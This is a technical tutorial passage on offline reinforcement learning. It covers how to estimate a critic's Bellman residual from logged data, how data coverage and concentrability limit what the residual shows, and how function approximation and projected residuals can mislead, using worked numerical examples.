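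### Two independent next states

With a simulator, one can draw two independent outcomes from the same state and action and multiply their TD errors instead of squaring one of them. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so

E[δ₁δ₂ | s, a] = e(s, a)².

At A, the correct critic gives a product of +1/4 when both draws go to the same state and −1/4 when they differ. The products average to zero, which matches the correct critic's true Bellman residual at A. Multiplying the residuals from two independent draws in this way is called double sampling. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) traces the need for it to a 1995 paper by Leemon Baird.

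The method needs no assumption about the critic, but it does need a simulator that can restart from a chosen state. Nobody can return a real patient or road junction to exactly the same condition to sample another transition. A log can replace the simulator only if its state-action pairs recur, which is rare when states are continuous.

The estimate is also noisy. For the correct critic at s_X, each product is +88.5 or −88.5. The misleading critic's residual is 0.1, which is 0.01 when squared, and reducing the standard error of the average product to 0.01 would take about 78 million pairs of draws. Drawing many next states at one state-action pair and averaging the products over all combinations of two different draws requires far fewer. The standard error is then inversely proportional to the number of draws rather than to its square root, so about 12,500 draws are enough. If the total number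 of draws is fixed, using more per state-action pair leaves fewer state-action pairs to test.

Maillard and colleagues analysed double sampling for critics that are linear in a set of features. According to the summary in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026), the fitted critic's true mean squared residual is at most its estimated value plus a term of order 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Halving that term requires four times as many samples.

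### Deterministic dynamics

If the state and action determine both the reward and the next state, y has no variance and δ equals the residual. At the original fork, one transition from each of the four state-action pairs gives the residual exactly.

When only the reward is random, the variance of y is the variance of r, which is the same for every critic. The squared TD error then ranks critics correctly but overstates all their residuals by the same amount. An operator who knows the variance of r can subtract it.

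Determinism has to hold for the states the critic receives. A deterministic simulator can produce transitions that look random if the recorded state omits a variable, such as a vehicle's speed. If no state-action pair occurs twice in the log, the log can't show whether this has happened.

### A separate regression for the backup

A regression that minimises squared error estimates the mean of its target given the inputs. Since T Q(s, a) is the mean of y given s and a, one can estimate it by fitting a function g(s, a) to the targets with Q held fixed. Averaging (Q − g)² over fresh data then estimates the mean squared residual. This works with logged transitions but requires one extra regression per critic, and any error in g affects the estimate.

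The A-split example shows how large that error can be. If the regression's features are identical for B and C, it must predict the same number for both. When the critic's values are the true ones, the regression predicts 1/2 in every state, and the estimated mean squared residual is 1/8 instead of 0. When the critic has the same limitation and values all three states at 1/2, the regression again predicts 1/2 everywhere, so the estimate is exactly 0 instead of 1/8. The estimated residual can therefore be zero even though a critic and a regression built on the same features are both wrong.

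BErMin, a method that Amir-massoud Farahmand and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2011, adds a correction for this error. Farahmand (2011), in *Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a chapter to it. As *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) describes the method, it scores a critic by

average of (Q − g)² + b,

where b is an upper bound, valid with high probability, on the regression's excess risk. The excess risk is the mean squared distance between g and the true backup. Because (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y², twice the score is an upper bound on the mean squared residual, apart from sampling error in the first term. For the critic that values every state at 1/2, the first term is 0 and the excess risk is 1/8, so the score is at least 1/8 and no longer looks perfect.

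Finding b is difficult. The regression's prediction error on new data is its excess risk plus the variance of y, and the data do not show how much of the error comes from each. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that BErMin treats a bound as known when it is generally unknown. Farahmand's thesis includes an algorithm for estimating the excess risk, but Zitovsky and colleagues consider such bounds often impractical to obtain in a tight form. They add that BErMin needs separate data for the critics and the backups, and that nobody had tested how well it performs. Their own method, Supervised Bellman Validation, keeps the regression but drops b, so it loses the guarantee against underestimation.

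*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes another correction, due to Antos and colleagues in 2008, which subtracts the regression's squared error from the critic's. Both errors use the same target y, so the variance cancels:

E[(Q − y)²] − E[(g − y)²] = E[e²] − E[(g − T Q)²].

The estimate is exact if the helper class, from which the regression chooses g, contains the backup of every candidate critic (Bellman completeness) and there is enough data to find that backup. Otherwise the estimate is too low by the regression's excess risk. With the regression that treats B and C alike, the estimate for the true values is 1/8 − 1/4 = −1/8. A mean square cannot be negative, so a clearly negative estimate shows that the regression is inadequate.

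This subtraction also bounds the mean squared residual for any g fitted on separate data. The mean squared residual is at least the difference on the left and at most the mean squared TD error, E[(Q − y)²]. The width of this range is the prediction error of g, which a better regression can reduce, but not below the variance of y. Logged transitions can therefore show that a residual is large without any assumption about the regression, but showing that it is small in a noisy environment requires an assumption or a simulator.

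One can also fit the regression to δ rather than y, so that it estimates the residual directly. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* does this, and in its experiments the method needed less data than Supervised Bellman Validation. This may be because a good critic's residual is close to zero everywhere, which is easier to fit than a complicated backup. When B and C have identical features, this regression correctly gives zero for the true values, but it also gives zero for the critic that values every state at 1/2, because the residuals of −1/2 at B and +1/2 at C average out.

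### Averages against test functions

The variance appears because squaring turns noise of either sign into a positive number. Minimax tests avoid this by multiplying δ by a test function f(s, a), which some papers also call a critic. Since f depends only on the state and action, it is a constant when one averages over next states, and

E[f δ] = E[f(s, a) · E[δ | s, a]] = E[f e].

An average over single transitions is therefore an unbiased estimate of the weighted residual. If the residual e is zero everywhere, the expected average is zero for every f. The test scales each f so that its mean square is at most 1, then takes the largest absolute average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected average is at most the root mean square of e, and it reaches that limit when f is e scaled to a mean square of 1. If the test functions include this scaled residual, the largest expected average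 equals the root mean square of e, and estimating it doesn't require sampling a second next state for each transition.

The wrong A-split values have residuals of 0, −1/4 and +1/4 at A, B and C. The average of f times the residual is zero for any f that is equal at B and C, such as a constant, because the errors there cancel. If f is 0, −1 and +1 in the three states, the average is 1/8 and the mean square of f is 1/2. Dividing 1/8 by the square root of 1/2 gives the square root of 1/32, or about 0.177, which is the exact root mean square of the residual. A set of test functions without this f or one close to it can pass a critic that violates the Bellman equation.

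Adding every possible function does not solve the problem. If no pair occurs twice in the data, f can be proportional to the observed δ at each transition. The largest average is then exactly the root mean square TD error, which again includes the full variance because f fits the noise.

Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much the averages can vary by chance. They accept a critic if every test function satisfies

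|average of f δ| / √(average of f² + λ) ≤ √(ρ/n),

where λ is a small constant that limits the influence of functions that are close to zero on the data. For finite sets, ρ is roughly the logarithm of the number of test functions times the number of critics, plus the logarithm of 1 over the permitted failure probability. With one critic, 1,000 test functions, a failure probability of 5 per cent and 10,000 transitions, the threshold is about 0.031, leaving aside a constant factor. A million test functions would raise it to 0.041. Enlarging the set is therefore cheap in this formula, but the threshold is coarse to begin with. Zanette and Wainwright scale values to be at most 1, and the fork's values go up to 100, so 0.031 corresponds to a residual of about 3. Reaching 0.1, the residual that misled the greedy policy, would take about 10 million transitions.

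The method keeps every critic in a chosen class that passes the test. It reports the range of their starting values as a confidence interval for the policy's return, rather than a single residual. The guarantee holds only if the class contains a critic that satisfies the averaged equations and predicts the correct return. For the return alone, one test function would be enough, namely the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data distribution. If the data cover the states and actions the policy visits, the average TD error weighted by this ratio estimates the average residual over those states and actions, which determines the critic's error at the start.

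In *Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Miyaguchi (2026) treats the search for f as a separate learning problem, which an operator can tune with offline data. The method divides the average by the size of f, but never by less than 1, so a tiny f cannot inflate the noise. This floor does not change the exact maximum, because any smaller f can be scaled up to size 1. The evidence so far is a proof of concept on FrozenLake, a small grid world, where critics selected by the score were about as accurate as the best candidate.

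The search for f is closely related to the regressions above. Substituting f = Q − g into the subtraction formula turns the difference between the two squared errors into the average of 2fδ − f². Its expectation is E[e²] − E[(f − e)²], so the best f is again the residual. Both methods therefore depend on the chosen class containing a function close to the residual, and van der Laan and colleagues note that a richer class requires more data and computation.

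### Reporting an estimated residual

With logged data and no simulator, an operator can proceed as follows.

1. Split the log into three parts by whole trajectories, since neighbouring transitions are related, and train the critic on the first part only. A critic can memorise its training data. If the log contains one transition from s_X, to s_L, a critic that values s_X at 39.6 has a TD error of zero there and a residual of −9.405.
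2. Freeze the critic, compute δ on the second part, and fit a function f(s, a) to it by regression. Choose the regression's settings by their squared prediction error on trajectories set aside within this part. The comparison is fair because every f faces the same targets and hence the same variance. A new critic changes the targets, so it needs a new regression. Zitovsky and colleagues tune on the same validation set that they use for the final estimate, which saves data but can bias the result.
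3. On the third part, compute the average of 2fδ − f² as a lower estimate of the mean squared residual and the average of δ² as an upper estimate.
4. Calculate standard errors by resampling whole trajectories, and extend the range by about two standard errors at each end. Treating related transitions as independent would usually make the range too narrow.
5. State the discount factor, the scale of the rewards, the source of the data and the class of functions that the regression searched. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a separate held-out figure for each step. It interprets a residual that is small on training data and large on held-out data as a sign of an overly flexible function class.

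In the data with 1 per cent of transitions from s_X, if the regression finds the exact residual and sampling error is negligible, the misleading critic's mean squared residual lies between 0.0099 and 0.0124, so the operator can conclude that this critic is not exact. The correct critic's range, 0 to 0.88, is too wide to show that it is the better of the two. A simulator that can restart from s_X would let the operator determine which is better. After 12,500 draws from s_X, the standard error of the squared residual there is 0.01, which contributes only 0.0001 to the error in the average because s_X supplies 1 per cent of the transitions.

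## Checking that the data cover the states that matter

An estimated mean squared residual is an average over logged transitions, so it contains no information about state-action pairs missing from the log. If the policy can reach such a pair, or if the best policy would, the residual can be zero on every recorded transition while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. This section's worked examples use deterministic transitions, so sampling noise does not affect them.

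### One missing transition

Suppose the log is missing even one state-action pair that the policy π can reach from a recorded pair (s, a). Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for any number x, there is then a critic with zero evaluation residual at every recorded pair and a value error of x at (s, a).

To see this, we can choose the residuals e first and then find a critic Q that has them. Such a critic exists for any e, because Q − T^π Q = e is the policy's Bellman equation for the altered reward r + e, which has exactly one solution. We set e to zero everywhere except at the missing pair. If π, starting from (s, a), spends a discounted share d of its time at the missing pair, the value error at (s, a) is d/(1 − γ) times the residual at the missing pair. Setting that residual to (1 − γ)x/d makes the error x.

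Their example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The log contains one transition, from s₀ to s₁. With γ = 0.99, a critic that values s₀ at 99 and s₁ at 100 has a residual of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 on that transition, although it is wrong by 99 at s₀. Multiplying both values by a thousand makes the error a thousand times larger but leaves the residual at zero. Conversely, a critic that correctly values s₀ at 0 but values s₁ at −100 has a residual of 99 on the same transition.

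If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an operator can restrict the critic to values between 0 and 100. This limits the error, but every value from 0 to 99 at s₀ still fits the log perfectly. Training can easily reach one of these solutions, because a method that minimises the residual directly can adjust the value of s₁ to fit the value of s₀. In simulated-robot experiments, Fujimoto and colleagues found critics with almost no residual but large value errors.

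By the same reasoning, zero residuals on the log imply zero value error there if the log contains every state-action pair that π can reach from the recorded ones. In a deterministic environment, an operator can test this condition by checking that, for each recorded next state, the log has a transition that starts there with the action π would choose. A run that stops at a time limit usually fails the test at its last state. The test is weaker in a random environment, because the log may lack possible next states that happened not to occur.

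### A log that only goes left

Suppose the data at the fork are collected by following π_L. The log contains two state-action pairs, taking L in s and staying in s_L. A critic gives these pairs their correct values, 39.6 and 40, and gives both R and s_R the value 0. The optimality residuals on the log are 39.6 − 0.99 × 40 = 0 and 40 − (0.40 + 0.99 × 40) = 0, but the greedy policy goes left and loses 18.81.

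This log contains all the data needed to evaluate π_L, and the critic predicts that policy's return exactly, so the critic claim holds. The coded-reward claim fails because it compares L with an action that nobody tried.

No other statistic computed from this log would help. If s_R gave a reward of 0.10 instead of 0.59, R would be worth 9.9 and going left would be optimal. The log would be the same in both cases, so any calculation based on it would give the same answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the general result, which Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021: when the data omit something the optimal policy visits, no algorithm can guarantee a better return than the policy that collected the data.

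A critic can also overestimate the values of states and actions missing from the log. Suppose the log comes from π_R, and the critic is correct on the right but values s_L at 100 and L at 99. Every recorded residual is again zero, and the greedy policy again goes left and loses 18.81. This time a trial run exposes the mistake, because the critic predicts a return of 99 and the policy earns 39.6. With the left-only log, a trial run would have missed the mistake, because the return would have matched the predicted 39.6.

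### Two averages that bound the regret

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove a regret bound that separates these two mistakes. Let J(π) be the return of π from the starting state, and let Q(start, π) be the critic's value for the action that π takes there. If π is the greedy policy for Q and π* is an optimal policy, the regret is the sum of three differences:

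J(π*) − J(π) = [J(π*) − Q(start, π*)] + [Q(start, π*) − Q(start, π)] + [Q(start, π) − J(π)].

The middle difference is at most zero because π takes the action with the highest critic value. The last difference is the critic's value error at the start, which equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average of Q − T^π Q over the occupancy of π. Since π is greedy, T^π Q equals T Q.

The difference J(π*) − Q(start, π*) is the value error for π* with its sign reversed, so it equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average of T^{π*} Q − Q over the occupancy of π*. Replacing T^{π*} with T can only increase it. Writing d_π and d_* for the two occupancies,

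regret ≤ { E over d_π of [Q − T Q] + E over d_* of [T Q − Q] } / (1 − γ).

The average over d_π, called the *overestimation term*, measures how far the critic's prediction at the start exceeds the policy's expected return. An operator who can run the policy can measure this term by comparing the prediction with the average return, without estimating a residual at each state or squaring anything.

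The average over d_* is the *underestimation term*. It is large when the critic undervalues the states on the optimal policy's path. Measuring it in the same way would require running the optimal policy, which we can't do in the cases where we need the test.

For the critic trained on the left-only log, the overestimation term is zero. The only non-zero residual is at s_R, where the backup is 0.59 and the critic's value is 0. The optimal policy spends 0.99 of its discounted time there, so the underestimation term contributes 0.99 × 0.59/0.01 = 58.41. The actual loss is 18.81. The gap of 39.6 is the middle difference, which the bound discards. A critic that values s_R at 40, so that L and R tie, has a residual of 0.19 at s_R. The bound is then 18.81, which equals the loss of a policy that breaks the tie by going left.

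For the critic trained on the right-only log, the underestimation term is zero instead. The critic's value of 100 for s_L exceeds the backup by 0.6, so the overestimation term is 0.99 × 0.6/0.01 = 59.4, which equals the difference between the prediction of 99 and the return of 39.6.

Replacing both signed averages with the largest absolute residual gives the earlier bound of 2ε/(1 − γ). Both bounds apply only to the greedy policy. Xie and Jiang also prove the signed-average bound with any policy in place of the optimal one, which matters when the data do not cover the optimal policy.

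### The concentrability coefficient

A log gives an average residual under its own distribution, μ, whereas the underestimation term needs an average under d_*. The concentrability coefficient converts one into the other. It is the largest ratio between the two,

C = max over (s, a) of d_*(s, a)/μ(s, a).

Since the optimal policy's occupancy d_* is at most Cμ at every state-action pair, the average absolute residual under d_* is at most C times the average under the data distribution μ. C is at least 1 because d_* and μ both sum to 1, so their ratio cannot be below 1 everywhere. C is infinite if the data omit a pair that the optimal policy visits.

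Suppose 1 per cent of the log consists of taking R at the fork and 0.1 per cent consists of staying in s_R, perhaps because runs that went right ended early. The optimal policy spends 1 per cent of its time on the first pair and 99 per cent on the second, so the ratios are 1 and 990, and C is 990. The critic that values R and s_R at 0 has an average absolute residual of 0.001 × 0.59 = 0.00059 over this log. Multiplying by 990 and dividing by 0.01 gives 58.41.

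An average residual of 0.00059 looks excellent because it is less than an eighth of 0.005, and a residual of at most 0.005 at every state guarantees a regret of at most 1. The table shows the same critic's results on different logs. Transitions that take R make up 1 per cent of each log, and the last column assumes that the overestimation term is zero.

| Share of the log in s_R | Coefficient C | Average absolute residual | Average that would guarantee a regret of at most 1 |
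|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.584 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 0.059 | 0.00101 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.0059 | 0.000101 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 0.00059 | 0.0000101 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | none |

The critic, its policy and the loss of 18.81 are the same in every row. Only the log changes, and the critic appears better as the log's coverage of s_R gets worse.

A short log can also miss a poorly covered state entirely. If each transition independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting in s_R, about 37 per cent of logs with 1,000 transitions contain none from s_R, and the measured residual in those logs is exactly zero. A log of 10,000 transitions would contain about ten from s_R, but the measured average would still vary by about a third from one log to the next.

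The previous section estimated a mean squared residual, which has a slightly different coefficient. Let w be the ratio d_*/μ at each pair. The underestimation term is the average over the data of w times the residual, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √E[w²] times the root mean square residual. At the fork, E[w²] is about 980 and the root mean square residual is 0.0187, which again gives 58.41.

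E[w²] is generally smaller than C because it equals the average ratio along the optimal policy's path rather than the largest. If a policy spends 1 per cent of its time at a pair with a ratio of 1,000, and the data match the policy well elsewhere, C is 1,000 but E[w²] is about 11. Xie and Jiang analyse a method that selects the critic with the smallest estimated residual. Given a suitable function class, the number of transitions the method needs grows in proportion to the largest E[w²] among the candidate policies.

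Reported coefficients are not always comparable, because many older analyses use the ratio at each time step instead of the ratio of occupancies. Xie and Jiang consider a long chain of states with a single action, and so a single policy, and data drawn exactly from that policy's occupancy. C is therefore 1. But the policy is certain to be in the tenth state at the tenth step, and at γ = 0.99 that state makes up less than 1 per cent of the data, so the per-step ratio is above 100.

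An operator who cannot run the learned policy must also bound the overestimation term from the log, which requires a second coefficient with d_π in place of d_*. Since π is learned after the data are collected, many analyses assume *all-policy coverage*, a single finite coefficient that holds for every policy. Che calls this assumption difficult to satisfy in tasks such as Go, where almost every state-action pair can be reached by some policy. Sampling all pairs equally often makes the coefficient finite, but it can then be as large as the number of pairs, which is 33 billion for the network of 30 machines.

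### An experiment with increasing mismatch

A bound can be pessimistic, so mismatch may cause less trouble in ordinary problems than the bound suggests. Geist and colleagues tested this on small random decision problems called Garnets. Each problem had 30 states and 4 actions, and each action led to one of two randomly chosen next states with random probabilities. Three of the 30 states gave a reward, drawn between 1 and 2, and γ was 0.99. The policies chose actions at random, with probabilities that depended on eight features of the state.

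The experiment compared two ways of improving a policy. The direct method maximises the average return from states drawn from a sampling distribution. The residual method minimises the average policy residual, T v_π − v_π, over the same distribution. Both used gradients calculated from the true model, so neither was affected by sampling noise or by the bias in squared TD errors.

Averaging the policy residual over the sampling distribution instead of the optimal occupancy multiplies the earlier regret bound by C, which here is a ratio between state distributions. The bound has no overestimation term because v_π is the policy's true value. The experiment is a favourable test of residual minimisation because it uses exact values, exact gradients and the smallest coefficient available from theory.

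On 100 problems in which both methods weighted all states equally, the direct method reduced the regret more. The policy residual sometimes rose while the regret fell. When both methods instead weighted states by how often the optimal policy visits them, they reduced the regret about equally well. Those weights are available only because the problems are fully known.

The main experiment varied the mismatch, again on 100 problems. Every run started in one fixed state, and regret was measured from there. The sampling distribution put a weight of 1/k on the optimal occupancy and the rest on the starting state, for each whole number k from 1 to 25. The coefficient is then exactly k, because the sampling probability at any state other than the start is 1/k of the optimal occupancy. At k = 25, the optimal occupancy gets 4 per cent of the weight and the starting state gets 96 per cent.

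The direct method's regret, averaged over training, did not change noticeably with k. The residual method matched it only when k was 1. As k increased, the residual method's regret rose steeply, then levelled off at about the regret of the untrained policy. Yet it achieved the lower residual throughout, so anyone choosing between the two methods by residual would have picked the worse policy whenever the mismatch was substantial.

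This is likely because eight features cannot represent the best action in all 30 states. Some residual must remain, and the method leaves it in states where the sampling distribution has little weight. At high k, those are the states the optimal policy would pass through. The sampling distribution always gives these states some weight, so the coefficient is finite, but a value of 25 can still be harmful.

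The problems were small and artificial, and both methods used the same fixed step size. Geist and colleagues reply that a better optimiser would change how fast each method reduces its own objective but not how residual and regret are related. A more practical limitation is that the direct method needs returns from each new policy, so an operator with only logged data cannot switch to it. An operator who can run policies has good reason to measure returns directly.

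### Measuring overlap

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that nobody can compute the coefficient exactly from data, since it depends on the unknown optimal policy. But an operator can measure how well the log covers available policies, such as the learned policy, an existing controller, a human expert or other trained candidates. If the log covers none of the good alternatives, it probably doesn't cover the optimal policy either.

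With few states, it is enough to run each policy in a simulator, record its discounted visits to each state-action pair and divide them by the frequencies in the log. The worst ratios and the pairs where they occur are more informative than a single coverage percentage. Suppose a log contains thousands of transitions from s_R but none in which the agent takes R at the fork. The log covers 99 per cent of the optimal occupancy, and the missing 1 per cent is the choice of R at the fork. A critic could then value s_R correctly at 59 and R at 0 with no residual on the log, and its greedy policy would lose 18.81.

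Dividing the number of transitions by E[w²] gives a rough effective sample size for a claim about a given policy. In the log where s_R makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, 10,000 transitions give an effective sample size of about ten.

With continuous states, the ratio has to come from a fitted model, which has its own errors. Che describes a simpler condition for critics that are linear in a set of features: the recorded features should vary in every direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is not close to zero. Checking this condition can reveal a feature that never varies in the log, but it does not establish that the log includes the path to the reward. When a critic has to generalise between states, even good coverage is not always enough.

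### Collecting data where the check is weakest

At the fork, two additional transitions, taking R once and then staying once, would reveal the problem, because the critic that values both at 0 has a TD error of 0 on the first and −0.59 on the second. The most useful pairs to add are actions that the policy rejects on little evidence, together with the states they lead to. More runs of the learned policy would not include them.

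How easily an operator can obtain such data depends on access to the environment. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a simulator that can sample any state-action pair, live interaction in which the agent must reach a state before it can try an action there, and a fixed log. Live interaction is the slowest way to reach rare states and may be dangerous. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes reward-free exploration, in which an agent gathers enough data to support any reward specified later, though this takes more data than a single reward requires.

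The mixtures in the Garnet experiment suggest a rule for planning data collection. If a fraction α of the data follows a policy's occupancy, μ is at least α times that occupancy everywhere, so the coefficient for that policy cannot exceed 1/α. For example, if expert runs make up 10 per cent of the data, the expert's coefficient is at most 10, however poor the rest of the data is. Because occupancy discounts later steps, the expert runs should end after each step with probability 1 − γ, or the analysis should apply the same discount when weighting their transitions.

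When no good policy is available to imitate, Geist and colleagues suggest that sampling states evenly can help if runs would otherwise concentrate on one starting state, but that a real improvement requires knowing roughly which states the optimal policy visits. Che warns against including situations that cannot arise in use, such as a cleaning robot placed on a shelf, because these can distort the value estimates for other states.

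### Restricting the claim to covered policies

If no further data are available, the operator can draw a weaker conclusion. The two-part bound holds for any comparison policy, so a log that covers an expert can support the claim that the learned policy does nearly as well as that expert. The left-only log supports the claim that the greedy policy is at least as good as always going left, which is true but gives no information about the 18.81.

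The overestimation term still matters, because a learned policy may leave the covered region for state-action pairs whose values the critic overestimates. Che describes the usual remedy, pessimism, which subtracts a penalty U(s, a) from the estimated value of each pair. In a problem with few states, U is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of times the pair occurs in the log.

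The two-part bound shows what this achieves. Suppose that U is at least as large as the error in the estimated backup at every pair, and that the critic equals its estimated backup minus U. Then T Q − Q lies between 0 and 2U everywhere. The overestimation term cannot be positive, and for any comparison policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) ≤ 2 E over d_π′ of [U] / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 1 only if the penalty averages no more than 0.005 along the comparison policy's path. Che reports a bound of the same form, from Jin and colleagues in 2021, for problems whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

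The penalty is designed to make the critic violate the ordinary Bellman equation, so a residual test of a pessimistic critic has to allow for U. Pessimism also doesn't reduce the underestimation term for an uncovered policy. At the fork, it lowers the value of R further, and the policy still goes left. Che notes that driving logs typically come from people. With such logs, we could claim only that the policy drives about as well as those people did, as measured by the coded reward.

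## What function approximation does to the check

With a table of values, training can in principle bring every residual to zero. Most critics are instead functions with adjustable parameters, such as weighted sums of features or neural networks. The functions that the parameters can produce are the critic's function class. These functions usually give similar states similar values, so the critic can estimate values for states missing from the log. But the class may not contain the true value function, in which case even unlimited data with perfect coverage cannot bring every residual to zero.

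### The approximation floor

Suppose s_L and s_R at the fork have identical features, so the critic must give both states the same value v. The residual is 0.01v − 0.40 at s_L and 0.01v − 0.59 at s_R. The two residuals always differ by 0.19, so at least one has an absolute value of 0.095 or more. Setting v = 49.5 makes the larger absolute residual as small as possible, with residuals of +0.095 and −0.095. This minimum, 0.095, is the approximation floor of the class.

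As in the earlier calculation, the two actions then tie, and a policy that goes left loses 18.81, the most the regret bound allows. More data would only make the estimate of 0.095 more precise. A feature that separates the two states would fix the problem.

For the mean squared residual, the floor also depends on the log. If a share q of the transitions starts in s_R and the rest in s_L, the smallest achievable mean square is q(1 − q) × 0.19². This is about 0.009 when the shares are equal and 0.00036 when 1 per cent of the transitions start in s_R, even though the class cannot separate the two states in either case.

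### The projected residual

Many training methods aim at a different quantity, the projected residual, which a function in the class can often bring to zero. These methods compute the backup of the critic and replace it with the function in the class that has the smallest mean squared distance from it over the data. This replacement is a projection, written Π, so the projected residual is Q − ΠTQ, or Q − ΠT^π Q for a given policy.

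With equal data from s_L and s_R, the backups of a shared value v are 0.40 + 0.99v and 0.59 + 0.99v. The closest single value is their average, 0.495 + 0.99v, which equals v when v = 49.5. The critic with this value therefore has a projected residual of zero, even though its ordinary residuals are ±0.095.

Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point or minimize the Bellman Residual?*, gives the exact relation for critics that are linear in their features:

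mean squared residual = mean squared projected residual + mean squared distance from the backup to its projection.

This is Pythagoras' theorem, since the part the projection removes is at right angles to the class. At the fork, the last term accounts for the whole mean squared residual of 0.009, and a method that minimises the projected residual leaves that term out.

The projected residual is popular partly because it is easy to estimate. With linear features, it is zero exactly when the TD error multiplied by each feature averages to zero over the data, and these averages can be estimated from single transitions. In effect, the critic's features serve as the test functions described earlier, so the check misses any error that the features cannot express.

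### How projection can undo the contraction

A zero projected residual does not in general limit the value error, because a projected Bellman operator need not be a contraction. Scherrer uses a two-state example from a 1996 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis. The first state always leads to the second, and the second always leads to itself. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The critic has one parameter, w, and gives the states the values w and 2w. The data contain both states equally often.

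At γ = 0.99, the backup of (w, 2w) is (1.98w, 1.98w). The largest error shrinks from 2w to 1.98w, as the contraction property requires. But the critic cannot represent two equal values, and the closest pair it can represent is (1.188w, 2.376w). Each round of backup and projection therefore multiplies the error by 1.188, so training diverges even though w = 0 is exactly right.

The backup shrinks the largest error but can increase the root mean square error over the data, here from 1.58w to 1.98w. The projection never increases the root mean square error but can increase the largest error, so the two steps combined may not be a contraction. They are a contraction when the data follow the policy's long-run distribution over states, because the backup then shrinks the root mean square error too. In that case, according to a bound Scherrer cites, the root mean square value error is at most 1/√(1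 − γ²) times the smallest error any critic in the class could have. The factor is about 7 at γ = 0.99.

No such bound exists for other data distributions. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) shows this with two states, each of which leads to either state with equal probability. The true values are 1 and 1.05 at γ = 0.99, and the critic class consists of all multiples of (1, 1.05 + ε). With ε = 0.001, the class contains an almost perfect critic. If 71.1 per cent of the logged data comes from the first state, Kolter's formula gives the following comparison.

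| | Nearly correct critic | Critic with zero projected residual |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the two states | 1 and 1.051 | about 10.5 and 11.0 |
| Largest value error | 0.001 | about 9.9 |
| Root mean square projected residual | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Root mean square residual | 0.0005 | 0.22 |

The critic with the smallest projected residual is wrong by a factor of ten. As the first state's share of the data rises from 71.1 toward about 71.14 per cent, the error grows without limit. Poor coverage does not explain this error, because the policy spends about half its time in each state and the concentrability coefficient is below 2.

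The ordinary residual separates the two critics clearly. Scherrer proves that, unlike the projected residual, it always limits the value error, up to a factor that depends on the transition probabilities and the data. But it isn't always the better training objective. In Scherrer's simulations, the critic with zero projected residual was usually slightly more accurate than the one with the smallest ordinary residual, though it was worse on average because it occasionally had very large errors.

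### Two processes with the same data and different residuals

Sutton and Barto argue that when the features hide part of the state, the ordinary residual (the Bellman error) is not learnable, meaning that no amount of data determines it. Their argument uses two processes with no actions to choose.

In the first process, state A gives no reward and leads to B. From B, the process either stays in B with a reward of −1 or returns to A with a reward of +1, each with probability 1/2.

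The second process has two versions of B, called B₁ and B₂. State A gives no reward and leads to B₁ or B₂ with equal probability. B₁ always gives +1 and returns to A. B₂ always gives −1 and leads to B₁ or B₂ with equal probability. B₁ and B₂ have identical features, so the log records both as B.

Both processes produce the same kind of log. An A with no reward is followed by a series of Bs, each with a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, until a +1 returns the process to A. If a critic values every state at zero, the residual in the first process is zero everywhere, because the average reward in B is zero. In the second process, the residual is −1 at B₁ and +1 at B₂.

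| Quantity for the all-zero critic | First process | Second process |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared residual | 0 | 2/3 |
| Mean squared TD error | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Projected residual | 0 | 0 |

A method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both processes, so its answer about the residual must be wrong for at least one. A second draw from the same state can remove the bias in squared TD errors, but here that draw would have to start from the same *hidden* state. A simulator can provide this draw if it saves its full internal state, but restarting from the recorded features is not enough.

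The two processes generate the same rewards, so the expected return from A is zero in both, as the critic predicts. The large residual in the second process therefore does not mean that the critic predicts badly from what it can observe. Whether the ±1 in B counts as noise or error depends on what we treat as the state.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) argues that the assumptions behind value-based guarantees can depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment. For example, a program that plays a video game often shrinks the screen image before the critic sees it. The state is the full image if we treat the shrinking as part of the agent, and the small image if we treat it as part of the environment. The program behaves identically either way, but the true value function may differ.

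Jiang's smallest example has one action and one step, and it can be described in two ways. In the first description, there are two equally likely situations, with rewards of 1 and 0. In the second, there is one situation, with a reward that is 1 or 0 at random. Both descriptions fit the same data if the learner cannot distinguish the situations. The function class contains only one function, which predicts 0.5 everywhere. This is the true value function in the second description but not in the first. A standard bound guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5 in the second description but only −0.5 in the first. The bound of −0.5 is uninformative because the reward is never below 0, even though the learner has no worse action to choose.

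Jiang concludes that ordinarily collected data cannot verify such assumptions. An operator who reports a residual should therefore specify the state representation used to compute it. For example, computing a residual from downsampled images treats any screen detail lost in downsampling as random.

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

*Realizability*, the assumption that the function class contains the true value function, held in one of Jiang's descriptions and failed in the other. The true value function is Q^π for a given policy and Q* for the optimal policy. Stronger versions require the class to contain the value function of every policy. Realizability removes the approximation floor because the true value function has no residual.

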